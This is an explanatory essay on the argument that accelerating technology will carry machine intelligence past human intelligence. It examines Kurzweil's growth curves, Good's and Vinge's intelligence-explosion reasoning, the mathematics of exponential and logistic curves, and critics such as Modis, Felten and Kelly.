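# Will accelerating technology carry machine intelligence past human intelligence?

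## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

The argument from accelerating technology is that machines will at some point reason as well as people do and, before long, much better. Its defenders base this conclusion on the history of computing, in which machines have improved at a compounding rate for about a century. The crossover is the moment when machines first reason as well as people. Many writers call what comes after it "the singularity", here meaning a time after which technological change outruns human understanding or control.

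Different authors put the argument differently, and some leave parts of it unsaid. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Technological progress, above all in computing, has so far been exponential: it has multiplied by the same factor in each equal stretch of time.
2. This growth will continue long enough to matter, which means at least until computers have the capacity that human-level reasoning takes.
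3. Enough computing power, together with enough know-how in using it, yields machines that reason as well as people.
4. Machines that reason that well can do research, including research on better machines, so progress speeds up further.

So machines overtake people, and then pull away from them.

Few defenders rely equally on all four steps. Some rely mostly on the growth curve of computing, others on what a research machine would do once it was built. The difference matters because we can learn little about the powers of a machine that can design machines from evidence that the curve is flattening.

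### Exponential growth

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives an example from the early Internet, which went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (servers) in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The network quadrupled both times, so its doubling time was one year. Its growth over the decade in between fits the same rate, since 20 million is a thousand times 20,000 and ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024.

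In symbols, a quantity that starts at $N_0$ and has doubling time $T$ reaches, after time $t$,

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

On an ordinary chart the early jump of 60,000 nodes would be a thousandth as tall as the later jump of 60 million, and nobody would see it. A logarithmic vertical scale solves this, because equal distances up the page stand for equal multiples. Both jumps then have the same height, since both are fourfold. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why the whole history comes out straight:

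$$\log N(t) = \log N_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T}\, t$$

This is the equation of a line, and the shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. If the plotted points bend upward even on a logarithmic chart, the percentage rate of growth is itself rising, and the growth is superexponential. (Kurzweil thinks computing has behaved this way. He puts the doubling time of computer speed per dollar at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by 2001.)

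People who project such a quantity in a straight line badly underestimate its growth. A forecaster who had seen 60,000 nodes added in two years, and who expected another 60,000 every two years, would have predicted 380,000 nodes a decade later, when the true figure was about 80 million. Kurzweil calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view and explains it by the fact that a short stretch of an exponential curve is nearly straight. With a doubling time of one year, each month's increase is only about 6% bigger than the month before, which is easy to miss.

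In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) adds the case of biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. But if the yearly output doubles every year, the whole job takes a little over thirteen years. He also describes the opposite mistake, made by investors who bid Internet stocks between 1997 and 2000 far above any price that even exponential growth could justify.

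Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to progress as a whole, assuming that its rate doubles every decade. From this he gets his often-repeated figure that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. The total comes to about 20,000 if each decade is counted entirely at the pace reached at its end (ten years at twice the pace of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times). If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is a little under 15,000. This difference barely affects the argument, which depends far more on the assumption that the pace keeps doubling for a hundred years and on what a "year of progress" measures.

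### From von Neumann to Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician, had planned a theory of computing machines. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". Technology and ways of life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

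Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it is Ulam's paraphrase of one conversation, and it mentions acceleration without specifying a curve or referring to thinking machines. Kurzweil nevertheless printed it in 2005 as a quotation from von Neumann and read into it the idea that progress is exponential. In his own *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann worried instead that an accelerating industrial revolution was running out of geographical and political room.

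The idea that machines would surpass people has a separate origin. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The timeline credits the first description of runaway machine intelligence, in 1959, to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked out how it might happen.

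In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) describes the mechanism in steps. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of a baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, Good expected an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below gifted human standards, but thought this unlikely.

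Three years later he compressed the idea into a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, is now called recursive self-improvement.

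Good's argument contains no growth curve or doubling time. It would work equally well if the first such machine took three centuries of slow, expensive work. Much of its force comes from defining the machine as one that beats people at everything. That includes designing machines, so the first improved design follows almost automatically. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the second improvement will be as large as the first or come as quickly, and an explosion needs something like that.

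The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined this mechanism to the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, quotes both Ulam and Good. Vinge remarks that von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge himself considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thinks that without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He argues that superhuman intelligence would speed up progress because the entities doing the work would be cleverer, and could create still cleverer entities on a "still-shorter time scale".

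Vinge supports this by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt to new problems at about the speed of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run the trial in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks machines that ran such trials much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. But the comparison rests on a single precedent, in which a brain outpaced evolution rather than redesigned itself.

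### Kurzweil's growth curve

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced computers of the day were about a million times simpler than the human brain, and that computers were doubling in speed every twelve months. Closing a millionfold gap takes about twenty doublings, so machines would match the brain's memory and speed by around 2020.

The sum shows why defenders of the trend worry so little about how hard the brain is to measure. Kurzweil admits that his estimate could be off by one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, even a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. An error in the doubling time matters much more. If it is two years instead of one, the wait goes from twenty years to forty.

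Kurzweil says that capacity alone does not make a machine intelligent. The organization and content of the hardware, which he calls the software of intelligence, matter equally. He proposes to get them partly by scanning brains and copying their circuits, and partly by training large artificial neural networks. He argues that once a computer reaches the human level, it "will necessarily roar past it". His reasons in this passage are advantages computers already have, not an ability to redesign themselves. Electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than neurons, and computers can store billions of facts without error and transfer their knowledge directly to one another. A machine that combined these advantages with human understanding would already be ahead of humans.

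In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil proposes a theory of why the curve should keep going, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of a technology produces the tools for building the next, so improvement compounds. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, it also attracts more money and effort, which raises the growth rate. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but in Kurzweil's account, engineers then switch to another and growth resumes. He wrote that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would end by 2019 at the latest, and that the exponential growth of computing would continue after that.

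The name "singularity" fits this picture only loosely. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks to zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the futurists' term the same way, with the rate of progress as the quantity that goes to infinity. An exponential curve stays finite at every point, however steep it gets. Kurzweil says explicitly that his growth rates stay finite, and that the break in history is a matter of perspective, a rupture only in the eyes of people who cannot keep up.

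### Two versions of the argument

Two arguments lead to the conclusion that machines will surpass human intelligence. In the trend version, mostly Kurzweil's, the long-running growth in computing carries machines to the human level and beyond. In the feedback version, Good's and Vinge's, the outcome depends on what happens when a machine takes over the work of designing machines.

The authors do borrow from each other's versions of the argument. Vinge based his date for the event "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In 2005 Kurzweil answered the objection that progress cannot keep accelerating once it gets too fast for people to follow by saying that machines will be doing the work by then. He had already written in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that technology "builds on itself" and will continue to do so faster once it controls its own progression. But unlike Good,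 who thought this feedback would start something new, Kurzweil thinks it will keep an existing curve going.

If computer hardware stopped improving ten years before it was due to reach the capacity of a brain, the trend version of the argument would be in serious trouble, because it rests only on the expectation that hardware will keep improving until it gets there. Good's version would survive with a delay, because someone might still build a research machine by writing better programs or spending far more on existing hardware. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make this independence explicit by arguing separately that people have a substantial chance of creating human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, vastly superhuman AI has a good chance of following. A reader can accept the second claim and still think the first is far too optimistic.

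Suppose instead that hardware keeps improving but research gets harder with every discovery, so that smarter machines produce only slightly smarter successors, and take longer each time. The intelligence explosion would stall, but the machines Kurzweil described in 1999 would still overtake people, because they rely on speed, memory and shared knowledge, on hardware that keeps improving.

An objection to the third step weakens both versions. If no amount of computing power and know-how gives a machine human-level reasoning, the trend leads only to very fast calculators and Good's loop cannot start. Vinge took this possibility seriously. He cited the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds. He also cited a conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much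 as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. At one doubling a year, closing that gap would take about 33 years. Vinge thought it might never close, because hardware designers would meet complexity they could not automate, and progress would level off before any machine could help them. In his account, then, the trend may continue only if machines start helping with hardware design in time.

### The steps in dispute

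The past growth of computing is the least disputed part of the argument, but many people dispute the wider claim that technology as a whole has grown exponentially. People also disagree about whether the growth in computing will continue. The law of accelerating returns does not settle this, because it depends on engineers finding a new method each time an old one reaches its limit.

Some people doubt that computing power produces reasoning. Others doubt that human and machine reasoning can be measured on a single scale, and without one it is unclear what "overtake" means. Another part of the argument is that machines doing research would speed up progress further. Good thought this explosion was beyond question, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that many people have questioned it since.

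## Does exponential growth have an inflection point?

Exponential growth has no inflection point. An inflection point is where a curve starts bending the opposite way, and an exponential curve bends upward along its whole length. People who announce that AI has reached "an inflection point" usually mean that rapid change is beginning. An S-curve does have an inflection point, but it marks where growth starts to slow.

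The proof takes two derivatives. The first gives a curve's slope and the second gives its bend. For a quantity with doubling time $T$,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN, \qquad \frac{d^2N}{dt^2} = r^2N, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

Since $N$ and $r^2$ are both positive, the second derivative is never zero and never changes sign.

An exponential on an ordinary chart does seem to have a corner, though, where a nearly flat line turns steep. Kurzweil calls it the "knee of the curve". In "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he labels it on a chart and writes that technology is beginning to reach it. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the knee moves when the vertical scale changes. Take a quantity that doubles every year. On a chart of its first ten years, the curve reaches a tenth of its final height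 at about year 6.7, so the corner appears near there. On a chart of twenty years, year 6.7 is well inside the flat part, and the corner appears at about year 16.7. Wherever the chart ends, the corner is a little over three doublings before the right-hand edge.

Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, so its location depends partly on who is watching. In his parable, a lake owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The pads kept doubling at the same rate as before, and on a lake twice the size he would have had one more doubling in which to return. Growth can therefore start to matter at a particular date, but finding that date requires knowing the size of the lake as well as the growth curve.

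### Three uses of the phrase

People often use "inflection point" to mean the crossover, or something close to it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believes the singularity has arrived, and describes the singularity as an inflection point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. Here one thing overtakes another, and neither curve has to bend where they cross.

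In business, "inflection point" tends to mean the start of faster growth. Status-Q's *Reflections on Inflections* (2019) complains about marketing managers who expect one in next year's sales and seem to mean the sharp bend of a hockey stick. Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel came closer to the mathematical meaning in a 1998 speech (Intel, *Keynote Transcript*), describing a change in curvature after which a firm either climbs to new heights or declines.

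Even a real jump in the growth rate need not be an inflection point. If a quantity growing by 20% a year starts growing by 100% a year, its curve bends upward both before and after the switch. A jump would be an inflection point if the yearly additions had been shrinking until then. The switch from 20% to 100% appears on a logarithmic chart as a corner where a straight line becomes steeper.

In the mathematical sense, the inflection point of growth that levels off is the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth is fastest. Each later year adds less than the one before. Someone who says that AI is at an inflection point in this sense is saying that half of its period of fast growth has passed.

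### Nine meanings of "singularity"

"Singularity" has the same trouble, and one of its meanings *is* an inflection point. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature:

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
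| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Something smarter than people comes into existence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
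| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflection point | Growth follows a logistic curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | the *Extropian FAQ*, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | few, if any |

Several of these could happen together, and Sandberg notes that many writers mix them (Vinge's 1993 essay uses more than one). But accelerating change conflicts with the inflection point of a logistic curve, where progress is at its fastest and slows afterward. Such an inflection point could occur, Sandberg writes, if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts. Each discovery would then leave fewer to find, and civilization would pass quickly from knowing almost nothing to knowing almost everything. He cites an estimate by David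 LePoire that puts the midpoint of physics, and so its singularity in this sense, at 1925.

### Four growth curves

Most of the dispute about the shape of progress concerns four curves. With the constant rate $r$ from above, exponential growth is

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{rt}$$

In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially:

$$x(t) = A\exp\!\left(b\,e^{ct}\right)$$

with $A$, $b$ and $c$ positive. The sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 is an example. Kurzweil derives this curve in the appendix to his book, The Singularity Is Near's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He assumes that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Those two assumptions alone give a plain exponential. The second level of growth comes from the rising investment in his law of accelerating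 returns, which he assumes is itself exponential.

Hyperbolic growth has a date built into it:

$$x(t) = \frac{C}{t_s - t}$$

The quantity becomes infinite at $t_s$, which is called a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. If $t_s$ is a hundred years away, the first doubling takes fifty years, the next twenty-five, and so on.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, $M$:

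$$x(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Modis explains that the rate of logistic growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Early on, almost all the growth remains, so the curve is nearly exponential. The inflection point comes at $t_0$, when the quantity is half its ceiling.

Of the four, only the hyperbolic curve has a finite-time singularity. Each doubling on it takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Doubling times also shrink toward zero on the double exponential. In the sequence above, going from 2 to 4 takes a year, from 4 to 8 about seven months, from 8 to 16 five months, and from 16 to 32 four. But these times shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

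The line between the two kinds of curve is thin. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec studied growth of the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{a}$$

This is a plain exponential if $a$ is exactly 1, but any $a$ above 1 produces a singularity, which comes at time $1/(a-1)$ for a quantity that starts at 1. With $a = 2$ that is time 1, and with $a = 1.01$ it is time 100. By time 100, a plain exponential with the same start would have grown by a factor of about $10^{43}$, so in practice something else would surely have interrupted the growth before then. Kurzweil considered such curves and chose the double exponential, partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Whether machines doing research would push $a$ above 1 depends on how strong the feedback is.

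In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students made the best-known hyperbolic forecast. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was more accurate through the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. From about 1993 the population fell below the curve, partly because birth rates had dropped. Sandberg thinks that such a failure is no reason to dismiss a model entirely. The equations of gravity also have singularities, and physicists take these as signs of where the theory stops applying. By this reasoning, von Foerster's curve described the past fairly well and showed that the pattern had to break before 2026.

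### How long an S-curve passes for an exponential

Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but has a ceiling of 1,000. Its S-curve is $1000/(1 + 999 \cdot 2^{-t})$. Here it is beside the pure exponential:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
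| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by 3%, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. After ten years the exponential is twice as high as the other curve, which has its inflection point at year 9.96.

The early gap is small because, as a fraction of the S-curve, it is almost exactly the exponential's value divided by the ceiling. The data therefore provide very little information about the ceiling until the quantity gets close to it. If the ceiling were a million instead of a thousand, the gap after ten years would be only 0.1%, and the inflection point would move to about year twenty. Ten years of good data could rule out a ceiling of a thousand, but they could not distinguish a ceiling of a million from no ceiling.

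Modis suggests that people can no longer confuse the two curves once they differ by 15%, which happens when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. In the example, that is a little after year seven, less than three years before the inflection point. With real data, the difference can take much longer to show. He found that an exponential fits total US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and that the two fits then diverge, at around 20% of the ceiling.

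A more sensitive test compares growth factors, which are each year's value divided by the previous year's. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* gives the rule that rising factors mean growth faster than exponential and falling factors mean slower. In the example, the S-curve's factor is 1.998 in the first year, 1.94 in the sixth and 1.49 in the tenth. Because the factor falls from the start, the S-curve bends downward everywhere on a logarithmic chart and has no inflection point there. The slowdown can be detected years before the midpoint, but only if the measurements are good enough, and researchers who fit S-curves to AI test results face the same difficulty.

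Modis goes further, arguing that a growth process cannot have a serious impact on society before it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, so at most fourteenfold growth remains at Kurzweil's knee. In his cases of oil, transistors and world population, he places the knee at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. This part of his argument is weak because the logistic formula does not include when people start to feel the effects, and he picked the knees by judgment. For oil, he chose the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. In the lily pad example, the fish were affected when the pads filled the lake, regardless of how many more pads a bigger lake could have held.

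### Does exponential growth lead to an explosion?

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten began a series of skeptical posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, argues that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to fall to zero, and that no theory gives a reason to expect this. Felten adds that even ordinary superexponential growth does not produce a literal singularity, and the double exponential is an example.

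Felten went too far when he also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that almost every measure of human output has grown that way over the long run. Population once grew by 0.001% a year, and later by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Christiano does not expect infinite growth either, but he asks whether growth rates can still climb to 10% or 100% a year, which most people would be happy to call a singularity.

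In his second post for CITP, Felten argued that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, but it doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold in fifty years without changing the basic nature of human life, because turning it into things people value brings sharply diminishing returns. His evidence from AI is that over more than thirty years of computer chess, computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially, while the playing strength of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. If machine design is like chess, and the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, then machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly and Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

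Whether progress in the chess example counts as linear or exponential depends on the choice of measure. Felten used Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% against the weaker player. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo points is an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill, and perhaps it is.

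### Is the singularity always near?

The writer Kevin Kelly raised a different objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay he reposted twenty years later. He argued that if the singularity is the point where an exponential curve turns nearly vertical, it will appear at the right-hand edge of the chart whenever the chart is drawn. Tyler similarly objected in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that no part of an exponential differs much from any other.

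Kelly's main example was Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", a chart of major events in the history of life and technology that stops some decades before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart's straight line to the present, which implied that the singularity was happening then. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have concluded that it was happening in 1800.

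Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see. He called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid" because both axes are logarithmic. A forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear and the axis for the growing quantity is logarithmic. Even then, the forecaster must check that the technologies behind the trend will not reach their limits.

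Kurzweil is right about the axes. The chart plots the gap between one event and the next against how long ago the event happened. A straight line sloping down at 45 degrees means that the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before the present. The rate of events then follows a hyperbolic curve whose singularity falls on the date from which the chart-maker counts backward, which explains Kelly's puzzle. Kelly took the chart for an exponential, but an exponential would be straight only if the time axis were linear. He was right that the chart can't be used to date anything, and Kurzweil agreed, writing that such charts show only that acceleration has occurred.

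Kelly's wider conclusion is that the singularity is therefore meaningless. That is true of a singularity defined by how steep a curve looks, but not of the crossover, because a growing quantity passes a fixed level on the same date however anyone draws the chart.

### Passing the human level

If human ability stays at a level $H$ and machine ability starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $T$ years, machines reach the human level after

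$$t = T\log_2\frac{H}{N_0}$$

years. Nothing special happens to the curve at that moment. Machines would get there without any acceleration at all, as Sandberg shows with what he calls a linear takeover, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line. He adds that people might still be taken by surprise, because they are poor at noticing differences between minds far below their own. Progress would seem negligible until machines entered the narrow human range, and they would soon leave it at the top. He quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly".

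A ceiling matters only if it is near or below the human level. In the worked example, if the human level is 100, the exponential reaches it after 6.6 years and the S-curve less than two months later, about three years before the S-curve's inflection point. If the human level is 900, the exponential reaches it after 9.8 years and the S-curve after 13.1, about three years after its inflection point. If the human level is 2,000, the exponential reaches it after 11 years and the S-curve never does.

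## Is technology as a whole speeding up?

Technology has clearly sped up over thousands of years. But over the past half-century in rich countries, most measures show steady growth or a slowdown, with the main exceptions in computing and communications. Kurzweil claimed much more in his 2001 essay, writing that the law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology" and that progress has been at least exponential since evolution began on Earth.

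Kurzweil's evidence starts with the gaps between milestones. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The gaps in between shrink fairly smoothly. To address the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, he also plotted fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They show the same trend.

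His logarithmic charts of single technologies show computer memory, communications and the number of Internet hosts all growing roughly exponentially or faster. In 2001 he put the doubling time of wireless capacity at 10 to 11 months. He also found that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, or about 180-fold in volume.

Kurzweil attributes technology's continued exponential growth to the switch from one method, or "paradigm", to the next as each S-curve levels off. The pressure to switch rises as the limits of the old method become clear. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep a vacuum inside them, they moved to transistors. Kurzweil admits that exponential growth in nature usually ends when something runs out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. But he thinks technology draws on two almost unlimited resources, the ever better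 tools left by earlier rounds and the ingenuity of people in changing markets.

### The milestone chart

Modis, who collected much of the data behind the milestone chart, is also its best-informed critic. He merged the fifteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet. In his 2012 chapter, he admits that only twelve of the lists were independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for his class.

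He also raises a more serious doubt, as devil's advocate. An acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either of them in a thousand years. Perhaps milestones crowd together near the present only because people know more about recent events.

Forgetting alone could produce the whole chart. If important events had always happened at the same rate, and an event's chance of getting onto a list were inversely proportional to its age, the gaps between listed events would be ten times as long at ten times the age. On Kurzweil's axes, that is a straight line. Adding more lists would not correct this, because the people who compile them all live in the present. They are also all human. Kurzweil's own list follows our branch of the tree of life, through the primates, the apes and the human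 family to the genus *Homo*, and people name the splits in that branch more finely the closer they come to us.

Still, forgetting can't fully explain the apparent acceleration. If people had been inventing things as important as printing every few centuries during the Stone Age, archaeologists would have found some of them. The acceleration is real, but the chart is a poor measure of its size. It also doesn't seem to go all the way back to the Big Bang. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the growth of complexity was slowing down for the first few billion years.

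Modis turned his milestones into a forecast. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, halving the time to the next one doubles the change. He fitted two curves to the resulting values. On the exponential curve, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. On the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve, they were due in 2033 and 2078.

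Two decades after the original forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2022) reported that the exponential's first three milestones had failed to appear, and still expected the S-curve's next two around 2033 and 2078. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI as a milestone, dates it to 2023 and expects the next around 2050. By that count, the S-curve predicted the AI milestone ten years too late and the exponential predicted it fourteen years too early. The exponential also predicted a milestone every six days, which has not happened.

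In the 2026 paper, Modis uses a shorter list, of fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire, and argues that change is now near its peak. His curve fits the milestones closely, but they give little direct support for a peak. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. Most of the slowdown is still in the part of the curve that extends beyond the data. Modis also acknowledges that the choice of milestones is subjective.

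### When a method runs out

Modis agrees that one S-curve often follows another, but *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) argues that slow periods separate them. Elsewhere, he expects these slow periods to last about as long as the bursts of growth. He also thinks the whole series eventually levels off along a larger S-curve. His examples are Italy's railways, which came in three waves, and the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four.

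Growth stays exponential only if new methods arrive on time and each multiplies performance by about as much as the last. Suppose each method improves performance a thousandfold over twenty years, or about one doubling every two years. If the next method arrives ten years late, performance plateaus for ten years. If each method adds only the same absolute amount as the one before, growth becomes linear. The law of accelerating returns assumes that new methods will meet both conditions, as they have so far in computing.

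Ceilings are just as hard to predict. In 2005 Modis concluded that the Internet rush was over. He put the ceiling on Internet use at 72% of Americans and 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union, and he expected about a decade of slow growth before a second wave. Instead, the share of the world's population online rose from 16% in 2005 to about 40% in 2015 and 68% in 2024, according to estimates by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

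Aircraft speed is the standard example of a technology that stalled. The Wright brothers' first airplane reached an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903. In 1976 the Blackbird, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 miles an hour, which is still the record for jet aircraft. Speed had doubled about six times in 73 years. If that trend had continued, jets would now fly at around 40,000 miles an hour, well above the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. Instead, the Blackbird and the supersonic airliner Concorde both went out of service, and passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could in 1976.

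Commenters on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* explain that satellites replaced the Blackbird and that Concorde was uneconomical. Kurzweil gives a similar explanation in his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, writing that transportation is "resting at the top of an S-curve" because people now use telephones and networks for much of what they used to travel for.

This is a reasonable account of why airplanes stopped getting faster, but it adds a condition to the law. Engineers already had a faster method, rockets, but too few customers would pay for it. A technology can therefore stop improving long before it reaches a physical limit if people don't want further improvement. Modis expects this to happen to computing power too, just as buyers stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators, but so far there is no sign that demand for computing is leveling off.

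### A narrower law

In the same reply, Kurzweil says that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. This claim is much narrower than one about all of technology. Airplanes, houses and power stations are no longer counterexamples, but the claim also can't support his estimate that this century will bring 20,000 years' worth of progress in general. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) had similarly found only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously.

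Kurzweil would probably answer that the narrow law will come to cover more of technology. In his 2005 book, he argues that information technologies will encompass all human knowledge and skill within several decades. Medicine, for example, becomes partly a matter of information once researchers can read and edit genes. But faster sequencing speeds up only part of developing a drug, because the drug still has to work in the body and trials take years.

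If technology as a whole isn't speeding up, the argument that machines will surpass human intelligence is only slightly weaker. Its first two steps require computing to grow exponentially for long enough, so they would still hold even if every other technology stood still. But the argument can no longer rely on a universal law to guarantee that growth. If some technologies stall and others don't, its proponents have to show why computing won't stall.

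### Daily life

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denies in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technology has been accelerating. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived into the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen far less change, mainly the computer and the birth-control pill.

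His list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since he chose what went on it. One reader replied with dozens of inventions since 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping. The mortality figure is better evidence, but it is ambiguous. American infant mortality fell from 26 deaths per thousand births in 1960 to 5.6 in 2022, which is nearly another 80%. Progress has been at least as fast as before in proportion, but much slower in lives saved per thousand births, because fewer infants were dying by 1960. Daily life may therefore have changed more in the grandmother's time even if medicine never slowed down.

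Nordmann also complains that enthusiasts apply Moore's law to fields where it does not belong. Brain-machine interfaces, which let people send signals from the brain to a computer, transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some forecasters concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this absurd, because sending each bit took great concentration. In 2023, though, two Californian teams reported brain implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but a new method got around the obstacle he had named.

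### More researchers for the same growth

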